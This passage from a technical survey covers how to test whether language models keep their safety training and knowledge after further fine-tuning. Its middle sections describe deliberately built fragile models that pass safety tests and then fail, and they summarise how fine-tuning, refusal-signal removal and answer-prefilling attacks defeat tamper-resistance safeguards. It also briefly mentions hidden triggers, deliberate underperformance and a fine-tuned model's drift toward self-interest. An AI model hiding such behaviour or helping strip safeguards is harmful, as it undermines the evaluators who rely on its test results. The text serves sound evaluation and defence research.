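The theorem proves that fragile networks exist, but not that anyone can make a fragile language model. So Bakman and colleagues made fragile versions of two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, and compared them with the ordinary versions. They updated each model with one gradient step on 32 examples, with a step size of 0.0001.

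The table gives scores on AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful requests. A score is the share of responses that a separate safety model judged safe. Alpaca and Dolly are general instruction datasets, and GSM8K contains mathematics word problems.

| Model | Before the update | After Alpaca | After other Alpaca examples | After Dolly | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 0.975 | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.975 |
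| Fragile Llama | 0.954 | 0.085 | 0.094 | 0.223 | 0.923 |
| Ordinary Mistral | 0.852 | 0.809 | 0.851 | 0.788 | 0.786 |
| Fragile Mistral | 0.948 | 0.044 | 0.232 | 0.080 | 0.853 |

The fragile models' scores before the update gave no reason to reject them. The fragile Mistral even looked safer than the ordinary one.

The fragile Llama's accuracy on trivia questions also fell, from 55% to 6%, because it began to give false answers. In a privacy test, both fragile models revealed facts about fictitious authors that they were supposed to have forgotten, but only after the Alpaca update. Their general knowledge was mostly intact, so the update had not simply broken them.

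The mathematics update had little effect at this step size, but it did cause failures at a step ten times larger, on fragile models made for that size. On a second automated judge's harmfulness scale of 1 to 5, the fragile Llama's average on AdvBench rose from 1.03 to 4.85 after the mathematics update, while the ordinary Llama's stayed close to 1. At a step ten times smaller than in the main experiment, the researchers did not manage to produce a model that passed the tests before the update and failed them after it.

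Further training on harmless examples repaired only part of the damage. The fragile Llama's AdvBench score was 0.185 after 200 steps of training on the original Alpaca examples and 0.317 after 200 steps on the others, both still far below its starting score of 0.954.

### Whether ordinary training produces such models

Bakman and colleagues built these models to fail, and they do not claim that standard training commonly produces such extreme cases. They call that an open question, but suggest that milder failures, which appear after several harmless updates or a few malicious ones, may occur naturally. Harmless fine-tuning is known to weaken safety training in ordinary models, though usually not in one step.

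Kim measured how lopsided two ordinary models became during pretraining. The attention layers of a transformer, the standard design for language models, use the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the output unchanged. In Pythia 410M, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout pretraining, the two matrices started at nearly the same size, but their sizes came to differ by a factor of up to six in the deeper layers. In the larger Pythia 1B, they stayed within about 4% of each other.

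Kim also fine-tuned three versions of a 774-million-weight GPT-2 model that all computed the same function: the released weights, a version with the matrix pairs rescaled to equal size, and a version with the query matrices divided by eight and the key matrices multiplied by eight. After 200 updates, the eightfold version disagreed with the balanced version about the most likely next token at 7.3% of positions, while the released weights disagreed with the balanced version at only 0.65%. These are single runs, but they suggest that the imbalance in the released weights had a small effect. A different training path is also not necessarily worse. In a similar test on a smaller GPT-2, the edited model ended up slightly better at predicting text. The difference would produce one particular harmful response only through deliberate choice or very bad luck.

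Another objection is that the proof uses two networks with identical outputs, whereas the fragile and ordinary language models only score similarly, so a sufficiently thorough test might tell them apart. Bakman and colleagues concede this in principle, but reply that for any fixed benchmark, someone could make a model that passes every item and remains fragile. Their reply is convincing for public benchmarks but less so for questions that are private or were written after the model was finished. However, the fragile models also passed safety tests that the researchers had not used when making those models.

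A real language model's weights are easy to change without changing its outputs. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) describes output-preserving rescalings of 7-billion-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses another output-preserving change to slow later fine-tuning. After further training, the edited and original models can score very differently. Kim rescaled a 124-million-weight model, changing its validation loss by less than 0.0001, then trained it for another 5,000 steps. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error derived from the loss, ended at 24.6, compared with 20.8 for the unedited model. The experiment measured how well the model kept learning, not what it forgot. Bakman and colleagues leave to future work the construction of a fragile language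 model whose outputs before the update exactly match those of a robust one.

### Evidence that remains available

The theorem rules out a guarantee based on outputs alone, but a good score can still be evidence. A tester who knows how a developer trained a model may reasonably consider a planted failure unlikely. The same score would not justify that confidence if the model came from an unknown source.

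Anyone with the weights can check them for signs of fragility. In the two-weight example, the values 10 and 0.1 show that the network is lopsided. A tester can also remove some of the differences before training. When Kim rescaled the matrix pairs in the released and eightfold versions of GPT-2 to equal size, the two versions gave identical predictions at every check during later training. This corrects simple rescaling but not every change a general matrix $A$ could make.

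*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses a model's internal activity to find planted triggers, deliberate underperformance and other concealed behaviours. All of these already exist in the model under test, so the results don't show that the method would find a behaviour that appears only after an update. A guarantee may be possible for someone who knows both the weights and the training procedure. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) calculates limits on the weights that training can reach when some of the training data change, then uses them to bound how much the model's loss can change.

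The most direct evidence comes from updating a copy of the model and testing it again. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, government testers currently evaluate a fixed model, and their evaluation is valid until the next update, when they have to repeat it. A trial update would give some warning of what the repeat will find, but it requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service. The result also depends on the data used for the update. One step on 32 Alpaca examples would have exposed the fragile Llama, but a tester who used mathematics problems at the same step size would have seen a safety score of 0.923 and probably approved the model.

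## Choosing the later training to test against

A trial update only shows how a model responds to that kind of update, so testers should choose later training that fits the claim they want to make. A company that wants to know whether its model's knowledge of chemistry will survive next month's fine-tuning can test against a copy of that fine-tuning. A developer who tells the public that nobody can remove a safeguard has to test it against deliberate attempts to remove it.

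### Four kinds of later stage

The simplest choice is the training stage that will come next, with the same data, settings and software. The result bears directly on the decision, and the tester doesn't have to argue that the test resembles real use. But the result covers only that stage, so the company has to repeat the test if it switches to another dataset or doubles the learning rate.

A developer who publishes a model's weights doesn't know how users will train the model next. Harmless training on unrelated material can stand in for that later training, as training on chemistry did for Feng and colleagues' music models. The material should be unrelated because data that use the tested ability could restore it and hide a loss. One dataset is a small sample of what users might train on, so testing with several supports a broader claim.

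The tester also needs a separate score for each ability or behaviour, because the same training stage can damage one far more than another. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), two safety-trained Llama 3 models complied with none of the harmful test requests before further training. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, they complied with 85.7% and 59.6% of the requests. Two other learned abilities, involving science questions and news articles, declined much less under the same training.

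A stress test is harsher than any training that users are likely to do, which makes differences between models easier to distinguish from noise. Sheikh's stress test on instruction data ran for only 20 updates, at three times the learning rate of the original training, and produced a gap of 36.2 points between two models that ordinary instruction tuning had separated by 9.6. The larger gap doesn't predict how much users will lose. It can be used to rank the models, but only if the ranking would be the same under gentler training.

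There is some indirect evidence that rankings do hold. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) sorted an instruction dataset into five subsets by how much each would probably damage a model's safety training. The subsets kept the same order at every learning rate tested, although the damage varied widely. After training on the riskiest subset at a low learning rate, the model complied with only 13.9% of harmful requests. The evidence is indirect because the experiment ranked datasets, while a stress test usually ranks models.

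In deliberate tampering, someone who has the weights and wants to remove a safeguard can train directly on the forbidden behaviour, try many settings and keep the best result. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, distinguish this worst-case security problem from the average-case problem of users who remove a safeguard by accident. A tester can study accidental removal by sampling typical settings and reporting the average and spread of the results. The average matters much less for tampering, because the attacker needs only one setting that works.

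### Settings that change the verdict

Safeguards on open-weight models are the best evidence that small choices matter, because their developers made strong claims and other researchers reran the tests. Qi and colleagues re-examined two of these safeguards. RepNoise trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful answers resemble random noise. Its developers reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) suppresses dangerous knowledge and then trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes TAR as the first method to withstand the paper's rigorous attack tests, some of which lasted 5,000 steps.

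**Random seed.** The seed determines the order of the training examples, among other things. The original RepNoise code never shuffled them, so it gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

They also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR, using a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores 25%. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score to about 45%. This time, the best of five attempts at each attack scored above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. The original figures fell within the range of the reruns, so they were genuine but happened to favour the safeguard. Results for ordinary abilities can vary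 as much between runs. In Sheikh's stress test, the extra loss ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points.

The choice of training software can affect whether a safeguard survives. The RepNoise code computed the loss on the answers, the questions and the padding (filler that makes examples equally long). Qi and colleagues found that a standard trainer with the same main settings broke the safeguard more reliably. They also found that 75.3% of the test items had appeared in the data used for training and attack.

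**Learning rate and schedule.** TAR resisted some attacks because the first few training steps produced very large gradients, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. A schedule that started with a lower learning rate avoided this and consistently recovered most of the knowledge.

A fixed learning rate can also mislead. Earlier researchers reported that filtering a model's pretraining data made it resistant to tampering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reproduced this apparent resistance in the unfiltered model with little effort, using an output-preserving change to the weights like those described in the previous section. Slow relearning may therefore reflect how the weights are scaled, even when the model still has the knowledge. Tuning the learning rate separately for each model would remove the simplest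 form of this problem.

**Number of updates.** More training doesn't always do more damage. Fraser and colleagues describe two studies of fine-tuning and safety with conflicting results. Harmfulness fell slightly between one and five epochs (passes through the data) in one study, but tended to rise with more epochs in the other. They add that most researchers run each experiment once, at one setting, because of the cost.

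Training on harmless data can undo a safeguard built to resist training on harmful data. Qi and colleagues restored much of the RepNoise model's harmful behaviour by training it on 100 harmless examples. They also restored most of the biology knowledge that TAR had suppressed, by training on the dataset that TAR's developers had used to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

**Full fine-tuning or an adapter.** TAR partly resisted one attack that used full fine-tuning, but the same attack largely succeeded with a LoRA adapter. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported this themselves, but only 2 of their 28 attacks used LoRA, and their main table averaged all 28. The result can also depend on whether the next user continues training an old adapter or starts a new one. In Sheikh's one-epoch test, the fragile model lost accuracy when training continued on its old adapter, but not when it used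 a new one. Someone who downloads weights with the adapter already merged in has to start a new adapter or train all the weights, so a test for that user should do the same.

The **prompt template** is the fixed text that surrounds each question, such as the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. The first public TAR model scored near chance when Qi and colleagues gave it bare questions, but above 45% when they used the model's normal chat format and had GPT-4o or a person identify the answer in its reply.

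TAR's developers then released a second version because biology material had contaminated the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities. The new version no longer had this weakness, but the 2024 preprint of *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reports that its answers to harmless biology questions had become much less natural. Their perplexity, measured with the older model GPT-2, was 16.4, compared with 3.8 for the unprotected model.

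### An untrained control and a second reference

If a model's score falls after a later stage, the training that produced the ability may have left it fragile, or the later stage may harm that ability in any model. An untrained control helps to tell these apart. This is the model as it was before the training under test, put through the same later stage. Sheikh's base model could already solve the mathematics problems and lost almost nothing in the one-epoch stage, so that stage doesn't generally harm mathematical reasoning. A control that lacks the ability before the later stage can't show whether the stage harms it, but can still show whether the stage teaches it.

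The control differs from the tested model in every effect of the earlier training, so it can't show which feature of that training caused a loss. To find that out, the tester also needs a model that acquired the same ability in another way. Sheikh suspected that repeated texts made reasoning fragile, and compared a model trained on repeated texts with two others trained on texts they saw only once. After one harsh stage, which trained a new adapter on puzzles with bare answers, the three models scored 3.5%, 13.3% and 35.4%. The model trained on repeated texts lost 10.5 points more than one of the others, possibly because of the repetition. But the losses of the two models trained without repetition differed by 23.5 points, so something else in their training or in the later stage mattered at least as much.

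All three had also lost most of their accuracy. When every score is close to zero, differences in durability are hard to see. They are also hard to see when the stage is too gentle, because no model loses anything. A tester can make the stage harsher for as long as the control keeps its score, then fix the settings before testing the other models.

Tampering is different because the claim is usually about survival. If an attack breaks every protected model, that is a clear answer, although the final scores don't show which safeguard lasted longest. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore test models every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. They combine safety $S$ and general capability $C$ at each step $t$ and add up the results:

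$$\text{tamper resistance} = \int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

Multiplying safety by capability at each time before adding the results prevents a model from scoring well by being safe at one time and capable at another. TAR came last of 11 models because it had lost most of its general capability. Its safety score, the share of hazardous questions it got wrong, averaged 0.917. Random guessing would give 0.75, so the model was probably failing to give valid answers.

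The best protected model, a version of Llama 3, scored 0.321, and Dahlgren and Muhamed say it beat the unprotected baseline, which scored 0.316. But the baseline was Llama 3.1, a different release, so the comparison has no matched control. The gap is also too small to mean much with only 100 questions per benchmark.

### Safeguards under longer training

An attacker can also keep training the model. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 safeguards and found that each is designed to resist a limited kind of attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack. They applied six of the safeguards to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, then fine-tuned every protected and unprotected model on the same 9,000 harmful examples. Each run lasted three epochs (3,375 updates) and used one of three learning rates. At 21 points during each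 run, an automated judge called StrongREJECT rated the responses to 1,000 harmful requests from 0 (useless to the requester) to 1 (fully useful), and the researchers measured general capability with 600 questions.

All 72 protected runs ended with a more harmful model than they began with. The increases averaged 0.372 but ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, so some were very small. Comparing the protected models with the unprotected ones is more informative than this count. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six protected models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one ended at 0.528.

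One safeguard, VAA, kept the harmfulness of Zephyr, a model derived from Mistral, at or below 0.069 throughout, but it had reduced the model's capability from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack. In some other runs, capability fell as harmfulness rose. Qwen3 with VAA, for example, ended at a harmfulness of 0.241, but its capability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, leaving the attacker with a less useful model.

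The experiment is weaker evidence about training length than its title suggests. In most protected runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over the same range of training as in the unprotected model, so many of these safeguards failed without an unusually long attack. Each run also used a single seed. The researchers can't say whether VAA on Zephyr would survive a fourth epoch. They take a useful check from earlier work on attacks against image classifiers and other neural networks. If doubling the number of attack steps makes the attack more successful, the original test was too short.

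### TamperBench

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is an open-source toolkit that applies the same attacks and tests to any open-weight model and automatically searches for attack settings that break it. The main study covered 21 models with up to 8 billion weights, five of them with added safeguards, and nine kinds of tampering. Two kinds used harmless data, six used harmful data, and one altered the model's internal signals without changing its weights. For each pair of model and attack, the toolkit tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result.

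The search excluded any model whose score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge test, had fallen by more than 10%. Without this limit, the search can choose a model that complies with harmful requests but is too damaged to help anyone. For instance, Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro when the search selected for harmfulness alone.

With the limit in place, every model scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT after at least one attack. The unprotected models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored 0.86 to 0.90. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the protected model scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the unprotected one.

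Harmless fine-tuning did much less damage than malicious fine-tuning. For the ordinary Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, the average score was 0.35 after harmless training and 0.85 after malicious training. Even 0.35 is probably higher than a typical user would see, because the search also kept the most harmful of its trials on the harmless data.

The toolkit also shows how easily a weak test can make a safeguard's benefit look large and durable. Hossain and colleagues created a mild attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, then tuned two safeguards against it. One of them, Booster, cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after the mild attack from 0.56 to 0.07. But after the full-strength LoRA attack, harmfulness was 0.82 or higher with every version of both safeguards.

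### Tampering without training

Even a thorough search over fine-tuning settings leaves out attacks that need no training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests two well-known ones on models protected by TAR and by SEAM, a safeguard designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. The first attack removes part of the internal signal that leads a model to refuse, and the second supplies the opening words of a compliant answer.

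According to the paper, the attacks raised the share of harmful responses from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, safeguard and benchmark. With SEAM, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights gave harmful responses at most 2% of the time before any attack and 73% to 96% of the time after the refusal signal was removed. An unprotected model reached 85% to 97%, so SEAM offered little protection against this attack, which it wasn't designed to stop.

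In these figures, a request counts as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack worked, while the score before the attack comes from the model's ordinary response. That makes the attack look stronger than a single attempt would be. But Kuo and colleagues chose ten variants in advance using separate requests, and these still succeeded against SEAM 70% to 96% of the time. The results for TAR are less clear. On one benchmark, 29% of its responses were already harmful before any attack, which doesn't fit the "below 10%" summary. For the same attack on that benchmark, the paper reports 33% in one table and 77% in another.

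*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* makes the same general point, that people who run a model on their own computers may not need to change its weights to bypass its safeguards. A safeguard that survives every fine-tuning test may therefore still fail against attacks that leave the weights unchanged.

### Matching the test to the claim

The table lists the minimum later training needed to support some common claims. Each minimum applies when the experiment uses the same test before and after that training, several random seeds, and an untrained or unprotected control.

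| Claim | Least later training | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The ability will survive our next stage | The planned stage, with its real data, settings and choice of adapter | The loss in each run |
| Recipe A is more durable than recipe B | One unrelated stage at several learning rates, harsh enough to separate the models but not to damage the control | The ranking, and whether it holds across settings; a second reference if the claim includes a cause |
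| The ability usually survives adaptation by other people | Several harmless datasets, with both full fine-tuning and new adapters, at typical settings | The average and the spread |
| Harmless fine-tuning will not remove the safety training | The same range, including ordinary instruction data and high but realistic learning rates | The worst result as well as the average |
| The safeguard slows down an attacker who fine-tunes | Harmful fine-tuning up to a stated number of updates, with settings tuned separately for each model | Harmfulness and capability throughout the attack |
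| The safeguard resists tampering | A broad search over data, settings and training length, with attacks designed for this safeguard and attacks that need no training | The worst result that leaves a capable model, and which attacks the search left out |

A developer who can't run the search in the last row can make a narrower claim. Qi and colleagues compare such a claim to a safe's rating, in which a TL-15 label means that the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A model's documentation could likewise state that what the model learned survives a given number of updates with specified training methods and a specified type of data.

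Most developers of leading open-weight models don't publish even that much. OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only such model that Casper, O'Brien and colleagues knew of whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026).

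## Measuring what was lost

A tester can repeat the test after further training and subtract the retained score from the immediate score. The result is the net loss, which can be close to zero even when the model has lost a lot, because new correct answers offset the lost ones. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 four-option chemistry questions correctly before further training. Afterward, it fails 90 of those 800 but gets 70 of the other 200 right. Its total falls only to 780, a net loss of two percentage points.

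### A score for every task after every stage

Continual learning is the study of models that learn one task after another. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed testing such a model on all $T$ of its tasks after every stage. The results form a matrix $R$, in which $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after stage $i$. The chemistry model's matrix might look like this if its owner trained it on law and then on code:

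| | Chemistry test | Law test | Code test |
|---|---|---|---|
| After chemistry training | 80 | 45 | 30 |
| After law training | 71 | 75 | 28 |
| After code training | 78 | 66 | 60 |

The diagonal holds the immediate scores, and the bottom row holds the scores at the end of the sequence. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato summarise the matrix with average accuracy and backward transfer:

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i}, \qquad \text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

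Here the average accuracy is 68 and the backward transfer is $\frac{(78-80)+(66-75)}{2} = -5.5$. A negative value means that later training has, on average, lowered the scores on earlier tasks. (Their third measure, forward transfer, concerns what earlier training adds to tasks that the model has not yet trained on.)

Average accuracy alone can hide forgetting. In one experiment, small networks learned to read handwritten digits rotated by a different angle in each task. Two methods finished with almost the same average accuracy, 0.55 and 0.56, but their backward transfer was −0.19 and zero, respectively. The first method had learned the tasks better and then lost much of what it learned. The second trained a separate network for each task, so training on later tasks could not change what it had learned on earlier ones.

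Backward transfer is also an average, so it would have been zero if the chemistry score had risen by nine points while the law score fell by nine. It leaves out the scores between the diagonal and the last row, such as the temporary fall in chemistry to 71.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) had the same problem when testing whether fine-tuning on harmful advice changes a model's behaviour. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although two of them had clearly shifted. Because these were the two largest shifts out of seven, they could have been due to chance, so Kaplan wrote new questions for both before the main experiment. On the new questions, the model again shifted clearly towards self-interested behaviour.

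### Counting the items that changed

A score on a single test is an average over its items, and it can hide losses in the same way. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compare the two versions of a model item by item. They argue that knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. For the chemistry model, the comparison gives four counts:

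| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 710 | 90 | 800 |
| Wrong before | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

*Forgetting*, $F$, is the share of all items that the model got right before the stage and wrong after it, here 9%. *Backward transfer*, $BT$, is the share that went from wrong to right, here 7%. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used "backward transfer" for a net change, which can be negative, but the item-level measure counts only gains.

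The two accuracies determine only the difference between $F$ and $BT$. A fall from 800 to 780 correct answers could come from 20 losses and no gains, or from 220 losses and 200 gains.

Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 7 billion weights, by training Qwen2.5 further on code. According to the 2025 preprint by Harmon and colleagues, its common-sense score rose even though it now failed some items it had previously answered correctly. After a correction for guessing, these losses made up 9.0% of the common-sense items, while gains made up 13.8%. In a category that covers sports and film recommendations, it lost 10.9% and gained 10.0%, so the losses and gains nearly cancelled out.

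### Correcting for lucky guesses

Some of the chemistry model's 90 losses may be questions it guessed correctly the first time and incorrectly the second, without ever knowing the answer. Harmon and colleagues estimate how often this happens by assuming that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the $k$ options at random. Every lucky guess then comes with $k-1$ unlucky ones on average, so a model with accuracy $a$ gets a share $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of the questions right by luck. The chemistry model got 200 questions wrong at handoff, so it probably guessed about 67 correctly and knew the other 733 it got right.

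To estimate the losses due to luck, they multiply the share of lucky guesses before the stage by the share of wrong answers after it:

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}) = \frac{0.20}{3}\times 0.22 \approx 1.5\%$$

Corrected forgetting is $F - F_{\text{chance}}$, or zero if that difference is negative. For the chemistry model, it is 7.5%, which is 1.5 points below the uncorrected value. The correction for gains is also 1.5 points, so backward transfer falls from 7% to 5.5% and the net loss stays at two points.

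The paper's example is wrong. For a fall from 80% to 70% on a four-option test, with raw forgetting of 10%, it gives a corrected figure of about 6%, but the formula subtracts $\frac{0.20}{3}\times 0.30 = 2\%$, which leaves 8%. Raw forgetting would also be 10% only if the model still missed every question it had missed before the further training.

A model can only forget items it already knew, so Harmon and colleagues also report the maximum possible forgetting, $(k\,a_{\text{pre}}-1)/(k-1)$, which is 73.3% for the chemistry model. Corrected forgetting is a share of all items. Dividing it by this maximum gives the share of known items that the model forgot, about 10%.

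The correction assumes that guesses are uniformly random and that a guess after the stage is independent of the one before. But a model may rule out two options and choose between the others, which makes lucky answers more common. The correction also assumes that the questions a model guessed correctly before the stage are no harder than average after it, but a question the model couldn't answer before is likely to remain difficult.

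The formula can give a positive forgetting rate even for a model that hasn't changed. If the model's accuracy is 80%, it doesn't know the answers to about 267 of the 1,000 items. If it guesses afresh each time, it gets 67 of these right in the first run and then 50 of those 67 wrong in the second. The formula subtracts only 13 of the 50 losses, so it gives a forgetting rate of 3.7%. If the model repeats its guesses instead, luck causes no losses and any subtraction is too large.

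The item counts give a better estimate for the chemistry model. A model that guesses independently each time gets an unknown four-option item wrong twice with probability $\frac{3}{4}\times\frac{3}{4} = \frac{9}{16}$. If the chemistry model guesses this way, the 130 items it failed both times imply about 231 items that it knew neither before nor after. It would have gone from right to wrong by luck on $\frac{3}{16}$ of these, or about 43, leaving about 47 real losses. The formula gives 75, and the figure would be 90 if the model always repeated its guesses.

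Harmon and colleagues checked their correction against a stricter measure, which counts an item as lost only if two runs before the training stage both got it right and two runs after it both got it wrong. The two measures correlated strongly across parts of the benchmarks. This supports using the correction to compare models, but it is weaker evidence that the percentages are accurate.

### Forgetting in public models

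Harmon and colleagues applied the corrected measure to almost 30 pairs of public models, each made up of a model and the version it was trained from. They divided 12 benchmarks into nearly 100 smaller tests. The appendix to the 2026 version of the paper lists 18 benchmarks because it also includes six sets of mathematics problems without answer options. In most cases, models could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, and the researchers ran every test at least three times.

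They call forgetting low if it is below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%. Most of the overall figures were low or moderate. The table gives examples from the 2025 preprint, as percentages corrected for guessing.

| Model | Further training | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Continued pretraining on code | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Continued pretraining on mathematics | 12.9 | 6.3 |
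| Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | Instruction tuning | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | Instruction tuning | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | Reasoning, from a base model | 8.7 | 14.3 |
| s1.1 7B | Reasoning, small dataset | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| INTELLECT-2 32B | Reasoning, RL | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | Reasoning about code, large dataset | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math Instruct 7B | Mathematics, including RL | 21.4 | 6.7 |
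| OpenMath2 8B | Mathematics, large dataset | 28.8 | 4.2 |

This is much less forgetting than McCloskey and Cohen saw in their small network, and less than many studies of language models had suggested. Harmon and colleagues surveyed ten such studies and classed the forgetting as high in seven. But "low" still covers substantial losses. The chemistry model's 7.5% would count as low, although it amounts to a tenth of what the model knew. OpenMath2 lost slightly more than half of what it could have lost.

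Forgetting also varies by subject, which overall figures don't show. After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 forgot only 5.9% of the science and technology items but 25.3% of those in the category with sports and films. Larger models usually forgot less. In the s1.1 family, forgetting fell from 7.7% at 7 billion weights to 5.3% at 14 billion and 3.9% at 32 billion.

A low figure can also mean that the training hardly changed the model. Harmon and colleagues suspect this happened with INTELLECT-2, which barely improved even on the mathematics its training targeted. Because of this problem, Feng and colleagues plotted retained loss against how well the model had learned its new task.

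The worst results came mostly from models trained on a narrow range of data, such as mathematics or code alone. Models trained on a broader mixture usually forgot less and gained more. Harmon and colleagues saw no systematic difference in forgetting between reasoning models trained with SFT and with RL. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of any one choice, because the finished models differ in many ways, including their starting points and the amount of training data. An experiment that held the data fixed could still show a difference between SFT and RL.

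Some of the measured forgetting was a change in how models presented their answers. Coding models sometimes put the right answer inside a program, where the scoring software couldn't find it. Other models gave a number when the test asked for a letter. Using a second language model to extract the answers made the outliers less extreme but left the overall trends unchanged.

The prompt also affected how much forgetting the tests found. The researchers gave base models a few solved examples to teach them the format, but gave instruction-tuned models only instructions. When they tested the base and code-trained models without examples, forgetting appeared much larger. A base model and its instruction-tuned version were therefore compared with different prompts as well as different weights, and some of the gains probably come from abilities the model already had. Separate tests are needed to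 determine whether a model can still produce a "lost" answer under other conditions.

### Testing the net change

The chemistry model's two-point drop might be an accident of which 1,000 questions the test contains. To check this, a tester can score each item as −1 if the model lost it, +1 if the model gained it and 0 otherwise, then calculate the standard error of the average. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains among $n$ items, it is

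$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]} = \sqrt{\frac{0.16 - 0.0004}{1000}} \approx 1.26 \text{ points}$$

The drop divided by its standard error is $z = 2/1.26 \approx 1.6$. If the model's underlying accuracy had not changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would appear about 11% of the time. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 5%, or a $z$ of 1.96. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 0.5.

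This is a paired test, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends whenever two models answer the same questions. Treating the two scores as results from separate sets of questions would give a standard error of 1.82 points and a $z$ of only 1.1. Pairing reduces the standard error because mostly the same questions are easy or hard for both versions, so differences in difficulty between questions cancel.

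For a given drop in accuracy, the evidence is stronger when fewer items changed. If the model had lost 25 items and gained 5, the drop would still be two points, but $z$ would be about 3.7. The 70 gains in the original example make it harder to tell whether accuracy fell, but they don't reduce the number of losses. A report of "no significant change" would be correct about the average but would omit that 9% of all the items went from right to wrong.

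To find out how many of those losses are noise, the tester can run the handoff model twice and count the items that change. Kaplan calls this a null test and cites an earlier study in which answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed between runs 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, respectively. If the unchanged chemistry model lost 30 items and gained 30 between two runs, about 60 of the 90 losses after training would need another explanation. This comparison requires no assumption about how the model guesses.

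### What an interval over items covers

The paired interval covers two sources of noise. One is the sampling of answers. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently. The other is the choice of items, since a different set of 1,000 chemistry questions would have given a different result. Miller separates their contributions to the variance of a score:

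$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

Here $x$ is the model's expected score on an item, which varies with the item's difficulty, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of a single answer to item $i$. The same formula works for a before-and-after comparison if $x$ is the expected change on an item.

Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces only the second term, the variance from randomness in the model's answers. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question four times then halves the total variance, and no number of repeats can remove more than two-thirds of the original variance.

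Averaging over many answers can help more in paired comparisons. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers and found that the random sampling of answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference that a paired comparison could detect was typically about 8 points with one answer per problem, and between 2 and 4 points when averaged over many answers.

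Making the model always pick its most likely token also removes the randomness, but Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour under test and can increase the differences between questions. In one of Miller's true-or-false examples, it triples the variance between questions.

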